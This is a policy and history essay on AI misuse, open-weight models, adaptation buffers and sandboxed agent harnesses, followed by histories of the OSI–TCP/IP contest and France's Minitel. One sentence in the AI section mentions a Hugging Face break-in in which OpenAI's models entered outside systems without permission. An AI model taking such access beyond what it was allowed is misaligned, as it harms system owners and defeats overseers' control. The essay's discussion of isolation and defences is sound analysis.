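The views described so far all rely on a company or a government being able to hold a dangerous model back. When Hall asked about open models, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied, "What's the alternative?" He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems.

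Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why control gets harder with time. Her April 2025 essay in the newsletter *Rising Tide*, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are best at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Training frontier models takes enormous computing clusters, so a government can find out who is doing it.

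The computing power needed for a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, falls quickly after someone first achieves it. Work that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

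#### Where the protection would go

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into revealing a password. He might use AI to collect public information about the employee, write a friendly email and sort the replies. No single step is malicious, and a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Training the model to refuse would deprive honest users of a useful tool, but without that training the criminal gets his email. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusal training reduces harmful output and hinders casual attackers, but they think the main defences have to come later, from email scanners, web browser protections and staff training, which work against a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

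Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face applies similar reasoning to AI agents. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around a model that lets it open files or run code. An organisation can limit what the harness allows, for example by letting an agent read customers' emails but not make payments, or by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach other systems. These limits apply equally to Chinese and American models and stay in place when someone retrains the model.

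Permissions and sandboxes protect people from their own agents, including agents that an outsider has tricked. They don't stop an attacker who builds his own harness and removes every limit. The target of such an attack needs software with fewer flaws and a quick way to fix those that remain.

Supporters of defence after release disagree about whether developers should also remove dangerous knowledge from models. Narayanan and Kapoor classify making a model "forget" abilities that have both good and bad uses as nonproliferation, an attempt to limit how many people can obtain a capability. With few exceptions they oppose such measures, because defenders would lose the same abilities. They also warn that if many services depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Toner is more willing to use technical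 safeguards as part of a broader strategy. As in the dispute over the open letter, much depends on the field. For example, few people outside a laboratory need a model that can explain how to make a virus more infectious.

#### Adaptation buffers

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, people can prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. In computer security, they could warn power grid operators, help them change their practices, build the newest AI into defensive tools, and plan for recovery from large attacks. In biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks and other protective equipment, monitor disease more closely, and develop vaccines that work against many strains.

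She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for a time, and researchers can learn to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. She therefore supports some delay in release. Unlike the lead that Amodei wants, the buffer protects people only if hospitals, software companies and governments use it.

Anthropic created something close to an adaptation buffer in April 2026. It announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found long-standing flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences first. By 26 June, Uren (2026) had written in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the argument about restricting Mythos irrelevant. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and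 New Zealand had issued a call to action, which Uren reads as an admission that nobody can confine such abilities to well-meaning users any longer. Hedlin reports that in July the British government's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

Defenders' use of those months is less encouraging. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) finds that Mythos and similar models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Until a flaw is repaired, attackers can use the next open-weight model to find and exploit it.

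#### Harms that outrun the defences

Some defences may take longer than any buffer lasts, as Amodei fears with an engineered virus. Toner concedes much of this, writing that a buffer may be too short or that a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She is not very optimistic about what happens if several threats arrive within a few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up, that a bioweapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can act on the first three now. They can check orders for synthetic DNA or track dangerous materials without waiting for a vaccine, and the checks work whether the buyer learnt his methods from an AI or a textbook. Restricting models delays access to dangerous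 capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely. A longer delay would require governments to restrict both open-weight releases and public access to closed models, and to keep tightening the rules as costs fell.

They also appeal to precedent, noting that programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and that, although anyone can download them, defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to knock large websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and small public agencies will be at real risk this time.

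This is a good argument against relying on permanent restriction, but it does not show that the defences will be ready. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the American government's work on resilience as underwhelming. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Today's best open-weight models have probably overtaken the closed models she was describing, so that buffer may be over.

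Toner excludes the risk that people lose control of AI, because humanity has never had to adapt to machines more capable than itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative and expect the same defences to help against it, partly because organisations will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that last point, since nobody had given OpenAI's models permission to enter outside systems, but it strengthens the case for better isolation.

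If these writers are right, how much harm AI does should depend little on which country has the leading model. Two countries that use the same Chinese model could fare very differently, depending on how quickly their hospitals fix software and how carefully their laboratories check orders. Usage filters and account bans should become less effective in both China and the United States as open-weight models improve. Permissions, isolation and screening should spread, because the organisations that adopt them protect themselves. The pace depends partly on Beijing, because defenders everywhere would have longer to prepare if it stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best weights.

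## Why the OSI network standards lost to TCP/IP

Users preferred TCP/IP to OSI, and it was cheaper. But more people could take part in drafting OSI than in designing TCP/IP, and the American government had paid for TCP/IP's development and required its use before anyone could buy OSI products. The forecast that American AI safety practices will fade as OSI did relies on a simpler version of this history, in which governments promoted an official standard and users chose a cheaper and more open one.

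Andrew Russell, a historian of technology, wrote the IEEE Spectrum account of OSI. He first studied OSI as a foil for the internet, but OSI veterans wrote to tell him he had missed much of the story. His later version gives them more credit than most internet engineers do.

### Datagrams and virtual circuits

Telephone networks in the 1960s used circuit switching, which reserved a line for each conversation. Packet switching lets many conversations share the same lines. The sending computer cuts a message into packets, and the receiving computer puts them back together. Paul Baran at the Rand Corporation in the United States and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory invented the method independently. In 1969 researchers funded by ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, built the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET.

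Engineers then disagreed about how much work the network itself should do. Suppose a computer in Paris sends "MEET AT NOON" to a computer in London as three packets of one word each.

With a virtual circuit, the Paris computer first requests a connection from the network, much like dialling a telephone number. The network picks a route, say through Lille, and each switch on the way keeps a record of the connection. The three packets all take this route and arrive in order. If the "AT" packet goes missing, the network has to send it again or report the loss. If the switch in Lille breaks down, the connection fails and the Paris computer has to set up a new one.

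Datagrams need no connection. Each packet carries the London computer's full address and its own place in the message, and the network forwards it independently. Louis Pouzin, who designed the datagram for the French research network Cyclades, told Russell that packets travel "one by one, like photons". "NOON" might go through Brussels and arrive first, and the network might lose "AT" without reporting the loss. The London computer puts the words in order. When it doesn't confirm that "AT" has arrived, the Paris computer sends the word again. If Lille breaks down, later packets take another route.

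The choice between virtual circuits and datagrams also affected who would make money. A telephone company can sell the reliability of a virtual circuit, but on a datagram network the computers at each end do the difficult part and the company only carries packets. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies, which had existing revenues to protect, favoured virtual circuits.

### The rejection of 1975

In 1972 researchers from several countries formed the International Network Working Group to agree on a way to connect packet-switched networks. Vint Cerf, an American computer scientist, was its first chairman. Pouzin, Davies and Pouzin's colleague Hubert Zimmermann were active members. By 1975 the group had agreed on a datagram design, and Cerf and Pouzin submitted it to the CCITT, the international body that set telecommunications standards.

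Telephone engineers dominated the CCITT, and they turned the proposal down as too risky and untested. Pouzin said that they accepted packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". In 1976 the CCITT published its own standard, X.25, which used virtual circuits.

The rejection split the group. Pouzin complained at conferences about "arm-twisting" by national monopolies, which everyone took to mean the French telephone authority. Between 1975 and 1978, the French government withdrew its funding from Cyclades. Cerf resigned as chairman and left Stanford University for ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn directed the development of TCP/IP, which drew on Pouzin's datagram. Many of the others, including Zimmermann, went on to work on OSI. The two camps became bitter rivals, although their leading engineers had started from the same design.

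### How the American government established TCP/IP

At ARPA, Cerf and Kahn no longer had to persuade telephone companies. They worked with a small community of ARPA contractors, and the Defense Department funded the work and then required its own networks to use the resulting protocols. *A DoD Statement on the NRC Report* (Postel, 1985) lists such orders from December 1978, April 1980 and March 1982.

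The ARPANET still ran an older protocol, or set of rules for exchanging data between computers. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting it, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Performance suffered until engineers had tuned the new software, and the centre that distributed the list of computers on the network was not ready for the switch.

ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency also paid researchers to write TCP/IP software for popular operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. Sun, a workstation maker, based its own operating system on Berkeley's version, so its customers received TCP/IP without having to ask for it. The National Science Foundation paid for two more TCP/IP networks, CSNET and NSFNET. In *Untold Internet*, Landweber (2015) recalls that support from the foundation and ARPA did not waver throughout the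 1980s.

The US government funded, bought and mandated TCP/IP, which made it as much a national standard as OSI was, although more governments backed OSI.

### The OSI committee

In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry, with French and American support, proposed a new committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They wanted standards for "open working", so that customers could connect machines from different makers. The standards were also meant to help smaller companies compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies.

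ISO appointed Charles Bachman, an American database expert, as chairman. He began with a reference model that divides communication into seven layers, so committees could work on different layers at the same time. Layer 1 covers physical media such as cables, layer 4 moves data between computers, and layer 7 contains applications such as email and file transfer. Bachman took the idea of layers partly from IBM's network architecture, but IBM's design connected terminals to a central computer, while his connected computers as equals. This appealed to General Motors, which had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers with largely incompatible equipment.

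The committee first met in full from 28 February to 2 March 1978, with dozens of delegates from ten countries. ISO's rules gave any interested party the right to take part in the design, a right ARPA's contractors had never offered the world's telephone companies. Each proposal had to pass through four stages to become an international standard. Bachman doubted the arrangement from the start, and in a talk that year he asked whether anyone could imagine ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations agreeing on anything in the foreseeable future.

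Bachman and Zimmermann allied with the telephone engineers of the CCITT, which brought the old dispute over datagrams and virtual circuits into OSI. Neither side gave way, so OSI included both designs. ISO published the seven-layer model as an international standard in 1984, and standards for particular services followed.

By then OSI looked certain to win. IBM, Honeywell and the minicomputer maker DEC had invested heavily in it, and the European Economic Community supported it. The internet was still a research network, and its managers kept commercial traffic off the subsidised backbone until 1992. A company that wanted to connect different makes of computer had good reason to wait for OSI.

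### Washington backs both sides

The American government was by now backing two incompatible standards. The Defense Department required TCP/IP, while the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, was helping to develop OSI. In 1983 the two agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to settle the matter.

The National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985) compared TCP with TP-4, the equivalent OSI protocol, which was partly derived from TCP. The committee found the two functionally equivalent and neither intrinsically superior. It expected the rest of the world to buy OSI, which would let manufacturers spread their costs over a larger market, and it estimated that the department could save 30 to 80 per cent by buying commercial products. It unanimously recommended that the department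 adopt TP-4 alongside TCP and eventually use TP-4 alone. Lawrence Landweber, a member of the committee, in 2015 described the contest and the government interference in it as costly mistakes for the world outside the United States.

The committee also saw the danger in waiting. TP-4 was not yet running in any large operational system, while the department's investment in TCP networks would grow by 50 to 100 per cent within eighteen months. If the department delayed for several years, its networks would be almost entirely TCP-based and very expensive to convert quickly.

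Russell writes that the Defense Department officially embraced the recommendation, but its reply of April 1985, which Postel reproduces, was more guarded. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, noted that TP-4 was not available as a proven commercial product. He asked for a transition plan based on the option that a minority of the committee preferred, under which the department would make a final commitment only after a successful demonstration. This option was slower, and each year of waiting added more TCP networks that would later have to be converted.

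#### The purchasing rule

In 1988 the Commerce Department issued a purchasing rule, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. Under NIST's revised text, *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), agencies had to specify OSI when they bought network products or services with the same functions as the profile's protocols. They could buy other protocols as well "for the indefinite future", and the head of an agency could waive the rule if it would harm the agency's mission or cost far too much. The rule was therefore narrower than Russell's description of it as a requirement that all computers bought by government agencies after August 1990 use OSI.

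Cerf and Mills (1990) pointed out in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* that the rule did not require anyone to convert an existing network. Each agency decided whether a purchase fell under the rule, and NIST was not responsible for enforcing it. Cerf, the co-designer of TCP/IP, was writing on behalf of the internet's governing board, which declared a "firm commitment" to adding OSI to the internet. Cerf and Mills expected both sets of protocols to run side by side for a long time.

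Many buyers seem to have complied with the rule without making much use of the OSI products. In 1994 the trade publication Tech Monitor cited observers who believed that most of the OSI technology bought under the requirement had never been unwrapped. Cole (2024), in *OSI and alternate reality*, recalls something similar from working at the computer maker Masscomp, which supplied X.25 and OSI-style email to European customers. He calls the products a "sales check box" and says that, as far as he could tell, customers bought and used little of them.

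When ARPA mandated the switch to TCP/IP in 1983, it ran the network, had working software to offer and could disconnect anyone who refused. GOSIP applied only to purchasing, so an agency whose purchase orders met the requirements could keep using TCP/IP.

### "Is OSI Too Late?"

Europe's research networks were among OSI's most committed supporters, and the European Union had a project, COSINE, to deploy OSI services for researchers. In May 1989 Brian Carpenter of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, gave a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" at the conference of RARE, the association of those networks. Carpenter (2016) recalls in *First Eurociscos* that the talk itself gave a mixed answer, but the audience's reaction was "conclusively 'Yes'". He received a standing ovation, his only one at a technical conference.

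In January 1990 a small committee that included Carpenter advised RARE to recognise TCP/IP as complementary to OSI and, for immediate use, preferable to any manufacturer's private protocols. That is broadly what happened, although some OSI projects continued for years. Carpenter thinks the British and German research networks were the most insistent on pure OSI, and writes in *Quantifying OSI* that the effort "all blew up by the end of 1989".

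Around 1987, Dave Crocker managed a department that was developing both TCP/IP and OSI software. The department asked customers what help they would need to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and found that they were interested only in moving from OSI to TCP/IP. Perhaps a quarter of his customers were in Europe. Crocker wrote in a 2013 response to IEEE Spectrum that one of them was ISO itself, whose computer manager told him that TCP/IP was the only way to do what ISO had asked for.

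By 1991 Pouzin, whose datagram had inspired both OSI and TCP/IP, was writing that governments and companies "never fail to recommend OSI" but that it was quicker to connect different systems with TCP products. DEC, which had planned to rebuild its whole network system around OSI, switched to the internet protocols soon afterwards.

### The revolt of 1992

OSI technology nearly became part of the internet. The designers of TCP/IP had not expected the network to grow so large, and by 1992 its engineers needed to revise how it assigned addresses and found routes. Several leaders recommended that the community consider, or even adopt, OSI's datagram protocol, CLNP. At a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 1992, hundreds of engineers protested the recommendation and then removed their leaders.

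Russell calls this a "palace revolt" and sees it as the classic example of a prejudice that led internet engineers to reject any technical insight from OSI. Internet engineers were certainly hostile to OSI. A 1990 textbook by one of them, Marshall Rose, called OSI technology largely "ugly" compared with the internet's.

Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls Russell's description "a gross mischaracterization". He thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning a fair comparison with the alternatives. But the Internet Activities Board, the small body at the top, chose CLNP before the community had finished evaluating the candidates. Engineers were already frustrated by how the board used its authority, and its choice brought the quarrel to a head.

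The two accounts differ more on motive than on events. Crocker was a participant with a side to defend, and Russell had interviewed OSI veterans who had their own. A crowd of several hundred could easily have included both people who disliked OSI and people who disliked the board, and neither account shows how many there were of each. The IETF went on to design IPv6, its own replacement for IPv4, and defined it in 1996.

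### How the mandate ended

Government use of TCP/IP kept growing while the American rule was in force. Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, compared OSI's official status to that of an official Olympic toothpaste, except that the government was paying. He wrote that the people who had to make networks work had been choosing TCP/IP in their designs for quite a while.

At the request of the White House budget office, NIST appointed a panel of nine federal officials to reconsider the rule. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), the panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. It advised agencies to choose protocols based on their need to connect with others, their existing equipment, cost and what was on the market, as well as a standard's official status. According to NASA's *IETF29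 FIRP Slides*, the panel also recommended that the government treat the IETF's standards as open, voluntary and international. Until then, senior managers had shown little respect for those standards, even though many networks ran on them.

The Secretary of Commerce approved the change in May 1995. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement that agencies specify OSI and let them choose among open, voluntary standards, including those of the IETF, ISO and the CCITT's successor. Agencies could still use OSI, and they did not have to use TCP/IP. By then TCP/IP had clearly won, and many agencies were already working around the OSI requirement.

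### Why OSI lost

Because OSI was open, its members' rivals could obstruct it. Hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, and delegates argued even over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". John Day, an American delegate, recalled that IBM's representatives exploited the other delegates' quarrels and "played them like a violin".

The best evidence of deliberate obstruction comes from *Some Network History* (2020), the memoir of a DEC engineer who chaired OSI's network-layer group. In 1987 IBM proposed adding part of its own network architecture to OSI, and DEC sent him to Tokyo to stop it. He was almost alone in opposing the proposal, but he got the meeting to begin with a study of what users needed and how far existing OSI work could provide it, and IBM's proposal failed. He adds that a chairman who wants a project to fail can assign it to a well-meaning person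 who never finishes anything.

The committees sometimes moved quickly, though. In 1985 the National Research Council found that ISO's recent progress had surprised even its supporters. The DEC engineer says the datagram protocol advanced rapidly after the datagram and virtual-circuit camps agreed to work in parallel, because DEC led almost all the work on it. A small DEC team also wrote a routing protocol, which passed through the committees almost unchanged. The virtual-circuit camp, which he describes as divided, never produced a design that anyone could build.

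#### Options added to settle quarrels

When delegates could not agree, they often put both answers into the standard. The OSI transport protocol had five classes, each suited to a different idea of what the network would do. The DEC engineer who designed the fifth, TP-4, writes that a complete implementation amounted to five separate protocols.

As a result, two products could both follow OSI and still be unable to exchange data. Cerf and Mills say this is why the government needed GOSIP, which picked one set of options for its suppliers. NIST had been holding workshops four times a year since 1983 to agree on such choices. According to Crocker, engineers in both the OSI and internet communities arrived with long lists of requirements, but OSI's committees tried to satisfy every item, while the internet's engineers looked for the items that all the lists shared and could deliver those early.

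OSI's surplus options did more to delay the standards and weaken customers' confidence than to slow the protocols. The networking textbook *OSI - a critique* argues that TP-4 running over CLNP could be almost as efficient as TCP/IP, and that such implementations existed. Together with the National Research Council's similar conclusion, this makes it hard to blame OSI's loss on inferior technology.

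#### Paid documents and free code

Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that buyers could choose TCP/IP, which was "free, available, you just have to load it", or OSI, which was more complete and elaborate but expensive.

The price of the standards documents probably mattered less than the software. Manufacturers had to buy each ISO standard on paper, but GOSIP cost $17 in print and was free to download for anyone with a network connection. DEC had a full version of OSI for years but sold it to only a few universities and research users. A DEC engineer's former boss thought TCP/IP won mainly because it came with Sun's machines. People who already had it found uses for it, and the World Wide Web soon gave everyone else a reason to connect.

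TCP/IP was free because taxpayers had already paid for it. Cerf and Kahn had not designed it for business, but Russell traces its commercial advantage to decades of government subsidy. Open-weight AI models are also free to download, but companies paid to develop most of them.

#### The installed base

Noel Chiappa, another internet engineer, wrote in a reply to IEEE Spectrum that Russell's history was accurate but gave too much weight to committees. The average user did not care how many classes the transport protocol had. Users wanted to reach other people, and more people were already on the internet, so the network effect favoured TCP/IP.

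The dates support Chiappa. The ARPANET had run entirely on TCP since January 1983, two years before the National Research Council found no large operational system using TP-4. By the time the purchasing rule took effect in 1990, Cerf and Mills were calling an immediate change unrealistic for reasons that included TCP/IP's large installed base, the shortage of OSI products, and unfinished OSI standards for routing, network management and directories.

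The slow adoption of IPv6 is further evidence that an installed protocol is hard to replace. The IETF backed IPv6 and no ISO committee slowed it down, yet in 2013, seventeen years after it was defined, it carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic. If the internet's own engineers had such trouble, OSI's chances by the late 1980s must have been poor, however good its committees.

TCP/IP's installed base explains why OSI could not catch up, but not how TCP/IP got ahead. It got ahead partly because committees delayed OSI, and partly because ARPA's funding and ARPANET's 1983 switch to TCP/IP gave the protocols users before there was a market for them.

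### What survived of OSI

Several pieces of OSI are still in use. The seven-layer model remains a common way to describe and compare networks, and *OSI - a critique* calls it a major success in that role. The DEC engineer suspects it is the only part of OSI most people have heard of. His colleagues wrote IS-IS, a protocol that finds paths through a network. Engineers later extended it to route internet traffic, and many of the world's large telephone companies use it.

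In June 1994 a contributor to an IETF discussion, *Call for participation*, wanted to salvage the useful parts of two standards from the "OSI rubble": ASN.1, a notation for describing the contents of messages, and X.500, a standard for directories. He wanted to replace the session layer with something that fitted on one sheet of paper. X.500's companion standard, X.509, defines the certificates that websites now use to prove their identity.

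OSI may also have helped TCP/IP. Crocker thinks OSI created the demand for open networks that TCP/IP then satisfied. The DEC engineer wonders whether OSI delayed IBM's own network architecture long enough to end its dominance and leave room for TCP/IP, but he does not think anyone will ever know.

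## Minitel and the rules that disappeared with it

Few organisations made much use of the OSI products they bought, but millions of French people used Minitel. Its users had protections that early web users lacked. The network did not reveal their identities to the services they visited, and the telephone company could not shut out a service without giving notice and consulting a committee. The web displaced Minitel over the following two decades, and most of these protections disappeared because they depended on the design of Minitel's network.

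### One session

In January 1986, someone in Lyon could reserve a train seat from home. The Revue française des télécommunications (1986), a trade journal, described the steps.

1. She dials 36 15 91 77 on her telephone. The local exchange passes the call to a gateway, which answers with a high-pitched tone.
2. She presses a key on her Minitel, a small screen and keyboard plugged into the telephone line. The terminal and the gateway start to exchange data, and the gateway sends a welcome page.
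3. She types SNCF, the short code for the French railways.
4. The gateway cuts her keystrokes into packets and opens a virtual circuit to the railway's computer over Transpac, the public data network.
5. The railway's computer sends back its first page, and she chooses her train.
6. She disconnects, and the charge appears on her next telephone bill.

The administration used Transpac as well as the telephone network because a telephone line carries only one call, so a busy service would have needed hundreds of lines. A Transpac link could carry 90 times as many Minitel sessions as a telephone channel. Transmission was so cheap as a result that the administration charged only for time, so a caller in Brest paid the same as one in Paris.

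The price depended on the number the user dialled. On 3613, used mostly by companies' own staff and customers, the service paid nearly all the connection cost. On 3614, which suited banks and town halls, the user paid 0.77 francs every two minutes. On 3615, used for newspapers, games and chat, the user paid 0.77 francs every 45 seconds, and part of the money went to the service.

The 3615 arrangement was called the Kiosk, after the newsstands of Paris. It let a small company open a service without handling credit cards, subscriptions or unpaid bills. An hour cost 61.60 francs. The administration passed five-eighths of this to the service and kept 23.10 francs, the same amount it earned from an hour on 3614. In IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, who wrote a 2017 book on the system, put the administration's share at one-third. They call the app stores of Apple and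 others a privatised version of the Kiosk.

### Free terminals

Households had no reason to buy a terminal before there were services, and companies had no reason to build services before there were users. The administration dealt with both problems by providing the first service itself, an electronic telephone directory, and giving terminals away. In early 1986 they were free only in certain areas, where they replaced the printed directory, and subscribers elsewhere could rent one for 85 francs a month. By 1991 the administration had given away five million, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). The British equivalent, Prestel, concentrated on helping companies set up services, and in 1986 its clientele was still small and mostly professional.

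The administration could afford this because it had a telephone monopoly and used the revenue to subsidise Minitel. In 1989 a government inspector reported that the project was not breaking even. The minister, Paul Quilès, replied that it had added about five billion francs of value in 1988, including manufacturers' extra sales and the tax on them.

The OECD's figures, for October of each year, show how quickly the system grew. The hours exclude calls to the directory.

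| Year | Terminals (millions) | Services | Hours of use per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.9 | 1,889 | not available |
| 1987 | 3.4 | 7,196 | 52 |
| 1989 | 5.1 | 12,377 | 70 |
| 1991 | 6.0 | 17,297 | 83 |
| 1993 | 6.5 | 23,227 | 90 |
| 1995 | 6.4 | 25,100 | 84 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 25,201 | 83 |

Much of the early growth came from sex chat lines, the *messageries roses*, which accounted for close to half of all consumer calls in 1987. Their operators paid people, often young men posing as women, to keep callers online for as long as possible.

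### A closed system or a public platform

Minitel has a poor reputation outside France. *An Antique Land* (Thierry, 2018), a review of Mailland and Driscoll's book, repeats some of the verdicts that the book disputes. The economist Eli Noam called Minitel "technologically backward", and the venture capitalist Jacques Vallée called it the "exact opposite" of the internet, a closed system that could not grow organically.

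Mailland and Driscoll describe Minitel as a public platform for private innovation. The telephone administration ran the network, and thousands of companies ran the services on their own computers. They could use any make of computer whose output followed the administration's free published guidelines. By contrast, the administrations behind Prestel and its German counterpart at first kept all the content on their own central computers. The freedom to choose machines defeated one of the French government's aims, to help French computer makers. Service providers wanted Unix, which the French manufacturer Bull did not support well enough, so many bought American machines.

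Entry to the system was less open. Every computer that offered a service needed the state's approval, and newspaper publishers, who feared losing their small ads, lobbied until the government reserved the Kiosk largely for the press. Levine (2024) remarks in *OSI and alternate realiv* that the publishers' fear proved correct. Entrepreneurs got round the press restriction by printing fake newspapers, the "ghost press", or by buying access from someone who had it. The restriction came more from a private industry than from officials.

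Vallée was wrong about the services, which grew more than tenfold in ten years with little central planning, but right about the network and the terminals, because outsiders could build on them but not change them.

### Why people stopped using it

Minitel use peaked in 1993 and then fell slowly. People used it for 65 million hours in 2000, according to a minister's answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Thierry gives a figure of 20 million hours for 2005. The network closed in June 2012.

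The timing suggests that Minitel's own faults stopped its growth before the internet took its users. *Lessons learned from Minitel for the Internet* (1998), a marketing paper that drew on France Télécom's studies, reported 14.5 million Minitel users in 1997 and about 1.1 million French internet users. Minitel had peaked four years earlier.

The most common complaint about Minitel was its price. In a 1994 France Télécom survey, 56.5 per cent of respondents called it too costly, and 91.4 per cent wanted lower rates. The OECD put the average price of consumer services in 1997 at 184 francs an hour, although its totals for sales and hours in 1996 imply about 74. Both figures are far above the 15 francs an hour the OECD gave for an internet connection, which also required a monthly fee. But the internet cost more to start using, since a computer cost at least 5,000 francs and a Minitel terminal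 was usually free.

Charging by the minute also gave providers little reason to make their pages quick, since a service that answered a question in one minute earned a fifth as much as one that took five. The Kiosk had brought thousands of companies onto Minitel, but by the late 1990s the OECD considered it the main obstacle to further growth.

The display was another fault France Télécom could not easily correct. Minitel used videotex, a 1970s technology that drew text and crude graphics one page at a time, without links or icons. Replacing the millions of terminals it had given away would have been very expensive, so the system could change only in large, infrequent steps. On the web, a company could redesign its site overnight, and users bought better computers when they wanted them.

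The network also forced all traffic through one operator. Minitel used a non-standard version of X.25 that kept services' computers from connecting directly to one another, so that the Kiosk could time every session. In June 1985 an overload caused Transpac to refuse some calls and cut off others, and the operator raised the number of switches from 28 to 39 by December. Users rarely noticed the arrangement otherwise, but it mattered because only France Télécom could change the display or the prices.

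France Télécom was also slow to connect Minitel to other networks. In *Minitel*, a post to an internet history mailing list, Cerf (2024) recalls that its managers flatly refused in 1983 when he tried to persuade them to link Minitel with MCI Mail, an American email service he had helped to launch. This is one man's memory after 41 years, and he gives no reason for the refusal. The OECD suggests a motive, since Minitel's lack of proper email protected the post office and the telephone service from competition.

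A gateway opened in 1988, but it mainly let people outside France reach French services. In 1994 it carried 1.3 million hours of traffic, about 1.5 per cent of the total. In *Minitel*, Brian Carpenter (2024) recalls that his group at CERN considered Minitel but rejected it because it depended on videotex and a single monopoly carrier. He adds that it usefully demonstrated what the public might do with the web.

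Crépin-Leblond (2024) writes in *Minitel* that senior people at France Télécom laughed at his 1997 presentation on the internet. They told him that it was in English, that people needed a computer to use it and that nobody could make money by giving something away. Since 1996, though, the company had been developing a cheap terminal that would reach both Minitel and the internet, and it had launched a version of the Kiosk online. It expected internet users to accept charges by the minute.

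### Whether Minitel delayed the internet in France

France was slow to adopt home computers. The share of French homes with one was 4 percentage points lower than in the United States in 1990 and 11 points lower in 1995, when it was 14.3 per cent. But the 1995 share was even lower in Italy and Spain, which had no system comparable to Minitel.

In a speech at Hourtin in August 1997, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel could hold back new technology and called for its services to move gradually to the internet. *Goodbye Minitel, welcome to the internet* (Bellon, 2020) treats the speech as a turning point in French policy.

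*Technological national learning in France* argues that the country's early lead in electronic commerce held the internet back there, rather than France Télécom's monopoly, which many had blamed. Brousseau and Kraemer (2003), in *Globalization and E-Commerce III*, agree that Minitel was good enough to reduce the incentive to switch, and say the same of EDI, a system businesses used to exchange orders and invoices. They also blame government and business leaders who were busy opening the economy to competition, and note that France's efficient supermarkets left shoppers with little reason to buy online.

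Minitel probably delayed French use of the internet by a few years, though nobody can separate its effect precisely from those of other factors. The delay was temporary, and by 2003 Brousseau and Kraemer found France taking up digital technology faster than other European countries.

### Anonymity and the telephone bill

The Kiosk made Minitel's users anonymous to the services they called. Because the telephone administration collected the money, a service did not need a caller's name or card number, and the gateway did not pass on the caller's identity. Each service received one payment per billing period for all its callers. The administration had to record traffic to bill for it, however, so users were not anonymous to the state. Toupin (2018) points out in *Sophie Toupin on Minitel, by Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll* that this raised questions about state surveillance.

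The web had no common billing system. Sites that charged asked for a name and a card number, and many free sites relied on advertising, which earns more when advertisers know who is seeing the ads. Minitel carried little advertising because the Kiosk paid its services. Users lost their anonymity when they left the Kiosk, though no government had decided to abolish it. An AI company's usage filters are fragile in the same way, because they no longer apply when users switch to another developer's model.

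European law has restored some control over personal data, but not the anonymity of Minitel. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, counts online identifiers as personal data and requires a legal ground, such as consent, for using them, so a site can still track visitors who consent.

Minitel bills did not show families or employers which services a person had used. Even an itemised bill, which subscribers could request, listed only calls to 3613, 3614 or 3615. An employee could therefore visit a chat room at work without the bill identifying it, and many companies blocked 3615 altogether. A 1997 EU directive gave telephone subscribers a similar protection, the right to a bill without itemised calls, and a 2002 directive kept it. That right does little for web users, whose visits appear in browser histories and advertisers' databases.

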